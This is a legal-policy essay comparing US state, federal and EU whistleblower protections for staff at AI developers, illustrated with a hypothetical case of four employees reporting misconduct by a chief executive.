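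Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him partly because of a memo he sent its directors criticising the company's security, which OpenAI denies. SB 53 now requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased models from theft, but no such law existed when he wrote the memo. A similar memo would probably be protected now if the researcher who wrote it handled AI risk and had found that the company was not doing what its framework described.

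Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the law's secure channel and the duty to keep telling employees about their rights, but argued that the protections fell short overall.

### California's older laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee in any industry, including those SB 53 leaves out. It covers reports of suspected violations of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. According to the text published by FindLaw, the employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. The employer may not punish someone because it thinks they might report, and may not punish a relative of an employee who reports if that relative also works there.

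SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee excludes engineers who have no responsibility for AI risk. They can still report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, because the breach violates a state statute, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right. They get no protection, though, for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Section 1102.5 also may not cover reports of misconduct towards a board, because the employee has to point to a statute, rule or regulation. An executive who misleads directors may breach the duty of loyalty, but in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, that duty comes mainly from judges' decisions.

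An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies such as lost pay. The penalty alone would be a minor expense for a large AI company. The section also makes a large exception for employers enforcing confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets or legal privilege.

Separate rules cover contracts. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022) explains that the "Silenced No More Act", in force since January 2022, broadened earlier limits on agreements that silence employees. An employer cannot use a non-disparagement clause in an employment contract or exit agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee reasonably believes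 is unlawful. The clause must state this limit.

The rule does not specify who must receive a disclosure, so it can help someone who speaks to a newspaper. But it only removes the contractual obstacle and does not by itself protect a current employee's job after the interview is published.

The California Civil Rights Department's *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022) gives an example of an unlawful clause, in which an employee promises not to make any statement that would cause "harm or embarrassment to the Company". OpenAI's old exit agreement similarly banned disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", although a court would have had to read the agreement's exceptions before deciding whether the ban was unlawful. The department also says that departing employees must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and OpenAI's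 seven-day deadline normally included exactly five.

Companies can still keep the amount of a severance payment secret, and an exit agreement can still include a general release of legal claims. The statute (Casemine, *Cal. Gov. Code § 12964.5*) also exempts settlements that an employee has negotiated after filing certain complaints, including complaints made through the company's internal process. Other California rules limit secrecy in some of those settlements, mainly when the dispute concerns sexual assault, harassment or discrimination.

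### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had no whistleblower section when the governor signed it in December 2025. Employees in New York can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's general statute. Section 740 protects current and former employees and some contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal, and the employee does not have to work on AI risk.

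The Illinois Whistleblower Act, which applies alongside the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, also covers disclosures about both legal violations and dangers. Since 2025 it has listed board members among the people inside a company to whom employees can report. A researcher in Illinois who wrote to an independent director would therefore not have to argue that a director counts as someone with authority over staff, as a researcher in California might.

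### The EU directive and the AI Office's reporting tool

European law protects a much wider group of people than the American laws described here, which mostly protect people who work for a company. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and company directors, including non-executive ones. The American laws would have done little for Helen Toner or Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board without being employed there. The directive would protect a non-executive director of a European company from being removed from the board for reporting a breach.

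The EU whistleblower directive only protects reports about breaches of EU law in the areas it lists, such as product safety, privacy or financial services. It now also covers reports of AI Act infringements, under a single sentence reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page. A "breach" can also be conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly breaking it. This might include an executive having staff record one training run as two to keep a model below a legal threshold.

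Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, whistleblowers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and an impartial person to follow up on reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. National governments decide whether companies have to accept anonymous reports.

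The European Union requires member states to forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and provide remedies for it. If a whistleblower shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another, justified reason. Whistleblowers are not liable for breaking an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and no contract can waive these rights. Each country implements these rules through its own laws, so compensation varies.

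The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can send documents in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Under the timetable in Pingen's (2026) *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

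People who reported a breach of the AI Act in the tool's first eight months could not count on the directive's protection against retaliation, and confidentiality was their main safeguard. The directive has covered such reports since 2 August 2026. But a researcher in San Francisco who uses the tool may still have to rely on confidentiality, because a European ban on retaliation is hard to enforce against an American employer over an American job, and the AI Office is not a "federal authority" under SB 53.

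### Sarbanes-Oxley and listed companies

The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies with shares registered for public trading and to subsidiaries included in their accounts. It has covered Google's parent, Alphabet, for years, but US courts have generally refused to apply it to people who work abroad, which would exclude most of DeepMind's staff in London. Anthropic came under it when it went public in November 2026. OpenAI is not covered until it lists its own shares.

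The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or breaks an SEC rule or another federal law on fraud against shareholders. They must report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company who supervises them or can investigate misconduct.

Newspapers are not on the law's list of protected recipients. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls, even though the law covers the kind of problem they were worried about.

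An employee who wins can get their job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration. But the employee has only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can lose the claim by waiting longer than that for an internal investigation to fix things. If the department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

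A listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must also give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. Anthropic's published policy on AI safety reports describes no route to independent directors for a complaint about the chief executive. The channel required of listed companies would provide one, at least for complaints about the company's finances.

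The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives some protection to staff at an unlisted developer if they report a suspected securities violation to the SEC itself. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any company from using an agreement to obstruct such reports.

### The proposed federal law

No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with bipartisan support. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons' office, says severance agreements and NDAs deter current and former staff from going to the federal government.

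The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes two subjects that protected disclosures could cover. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign power, steal AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger that AI poses to the public. Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security would fit the first definition well, so he would not have needed to find a violation of the law or of a promise in a safety framework.

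Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 1792*. Employees who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if it did not act. Those who proved their case could get their job back and double their lost pay. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legal 500 gives the time limit as six years, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. The bill offers no rewards like those the SEC pays.

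The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. A group of 22 organisations wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and someone would then have to reintroduce it.

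Another congressional proposal, a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June, included whistleblower protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The draft might have given employees a federal right while suspending some of the state transparency rules whose violations they can now report.

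### Four disclosures about one chief executive

Suppose Anton runs a large AI developer listed on a US stock exchange, and Ruth works there. Four people each know something about him.

- Ruth has the slides in which Anton told the directors that her team had approved a model. It had refused, and Anton released the model anyway, although the company's published framework requires approval.
- Omar, a finance manager, finds that Anton steered a $40 million computing contract to a firm in which he owns a 20% stake.
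- Lena, a vice president, learns that Anton promised the same job to her and a colleague, then told each that the other was plotting.
- Mei, who works in human resources, sees Anton demote an engineer, Felix, for telling his manager about the release.

The table assumes that each of them works where the law in question applies and makes the disclosure to a recipient the law allows.

| Law | Ruth: the false slides | Omar: the contract | Lena: the plotting stories | Mei: the demotion |
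|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, because the release broke the framework | No | No | No, since she does not handle AI risk |
| California's section 1102.5 | Yes, because breaking the framework violates a state statute | Only if she or he can point to a broken statute or rule, such as one on fraud | No | Yes, because punishing Felix for a protected report also violates a statute |
| California's limits on secrecy clauses | Yes, but only against the contract | The same, if Omar reasonably thinks the deal unlawful | Only if it was harassment or discrimination | Yes, but only against the contract |
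| General laws in New York and Illinois | Yes, if she suspects a violation or a substantial danger | Only if he suspects a violation | No | Probably, as retaliation is unlawful there too |
| EU directive | Yes, if the release may have broken the AI Act | Probably not | No | Only if she also reports such a release |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if Anton's lie may have misled investors too | Yes, if the company may have hidden his stake from shareholders | No | Only if she also reports a suspected fraud on investors |
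| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if Anton failed to deal with a serious danger | Probably not | No | Perhaps, if she also reports the danger |

Ruth has the most protection, but almost all of it comes from the model's release and very little from Anton's lie to the directors. If her team had refused approval and Anton had quietly delayed the model, he would have deceived the directors just as badly, but her claim would have been much weaker.

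Omar's position depends on whether the company's shares trade publicly. If they do, hiding Anton's stake would probably break one of the SEC's disclosure rules on insiders' deals, and Omar could report it under Sarbanes-Oxley. If they don't, he would have to find another law that Anton had broken. If Anton had told the directors about his stake and let them decide without him, there might be nothing unlawful to report, even if the firm's computers were overpriced.

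Felix can bring his own claim because Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law. If he had instead complained that Anton shouted at people in meetings, Anton could probably have demoted him without breaking any law in the table, unless the shouting was connected with something like race or sex.

Proving the reason for a demotion is also hard. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for stronger federal protection and cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. In the preceding weeks, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish which account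 is right.

California law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason, so Felix would still need evidence that Anton's reason was false. The presumption would help Felix most if Anton had given no reason.

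### Why Lena's report falls outside

The directors might learn more about Anton's honesty from Lena's evidence than from Omar's contract. Her evidence closely resembles Murati's testimony about how Altman treated his executives, which Altman disputes. But Anton broke no statute by promising one job to two people, and nobody outside the company was in danger.

Lawmakers have reasons to stop there. A court can check a contract against a disclosure rule, or a release date against a safety framework, but it would struggle to decide whether Anton was manipulating his deputies or had changed his mind and handled it badly. If every complaint about a devious boss counted as whistleblowing, a manager facing dismissal for poor work could file one first and make the company justify the dismissal in court. Judges might then become less patient with real whistleblowers.

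Lena can still take the matter to an independent director and hope that the company's own policy protects her. California also forbids employers to punish staff for disclosing information about "working conditions", no matter whom they tell (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Her lawyer could argue that working under an executive who turns colleagues against each other is a working condition, though a judge might think the phrase refers to things like hours, safety and pay. Federal labour law protects ordinary employees who discuss such problems together, but it excludes supervisors, and the people whom a chief executive turns against each other are nearly always supervisors.

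Lena's position would change if Anton's stories hid something the law covers. Suppose he had told Lena that her colleague had approved the model's release, and told the colleague that Lena had. Their conflicting accounts would then be evidence of how the company broke its framework, and she could report them along with the release.

### Trade secrets

AI companies have good reason to worry about whistleblowers revealing secrets, because they cannot undo a disclosure. Most of these laws protect people who are reasonably mistaken, so an employee could reveal valuable designs over a danger that turns out not to exist. Agencies can also leak the information they receive, and an employee about to join a rival could copy far more than a report requires and call it evidence.

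Supporters of stronger protection can answer that, under these laws, reports mostly go to officials and managers, who have no reason to build a competing model. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. Before sharing a report with another part of government, the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary of the reports without names or trade secrets. A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

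That answer is convincing for reports to the authorities about illegal conduct. It is weaker for disclosures to the press, which is one reason most of the American laws do not protect them. It also leaves a gap for dangers that break no law, because the federal immunity covers only suspected violations. SB 53's whistleblower section has no exception for trade secrets, so the company could not legally punish Ruth for reporting such a danger to the attorney general. An engineer outside her team would have to rely on section 1102.5, which has that exception and does not cover lawful dangers.

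The worry is weakest when a disclosure concerns an executive's honesty. Ruth can black out every technical result and still show that Anton lied, using the date of the meeting, the sentence on his slide and her team's written refusal. Omar's case is a little harder because the price in the computing contract may be a trade secret. But Anton's wish to hide his 20% stake in the supplier does not make that stake a trade secret.
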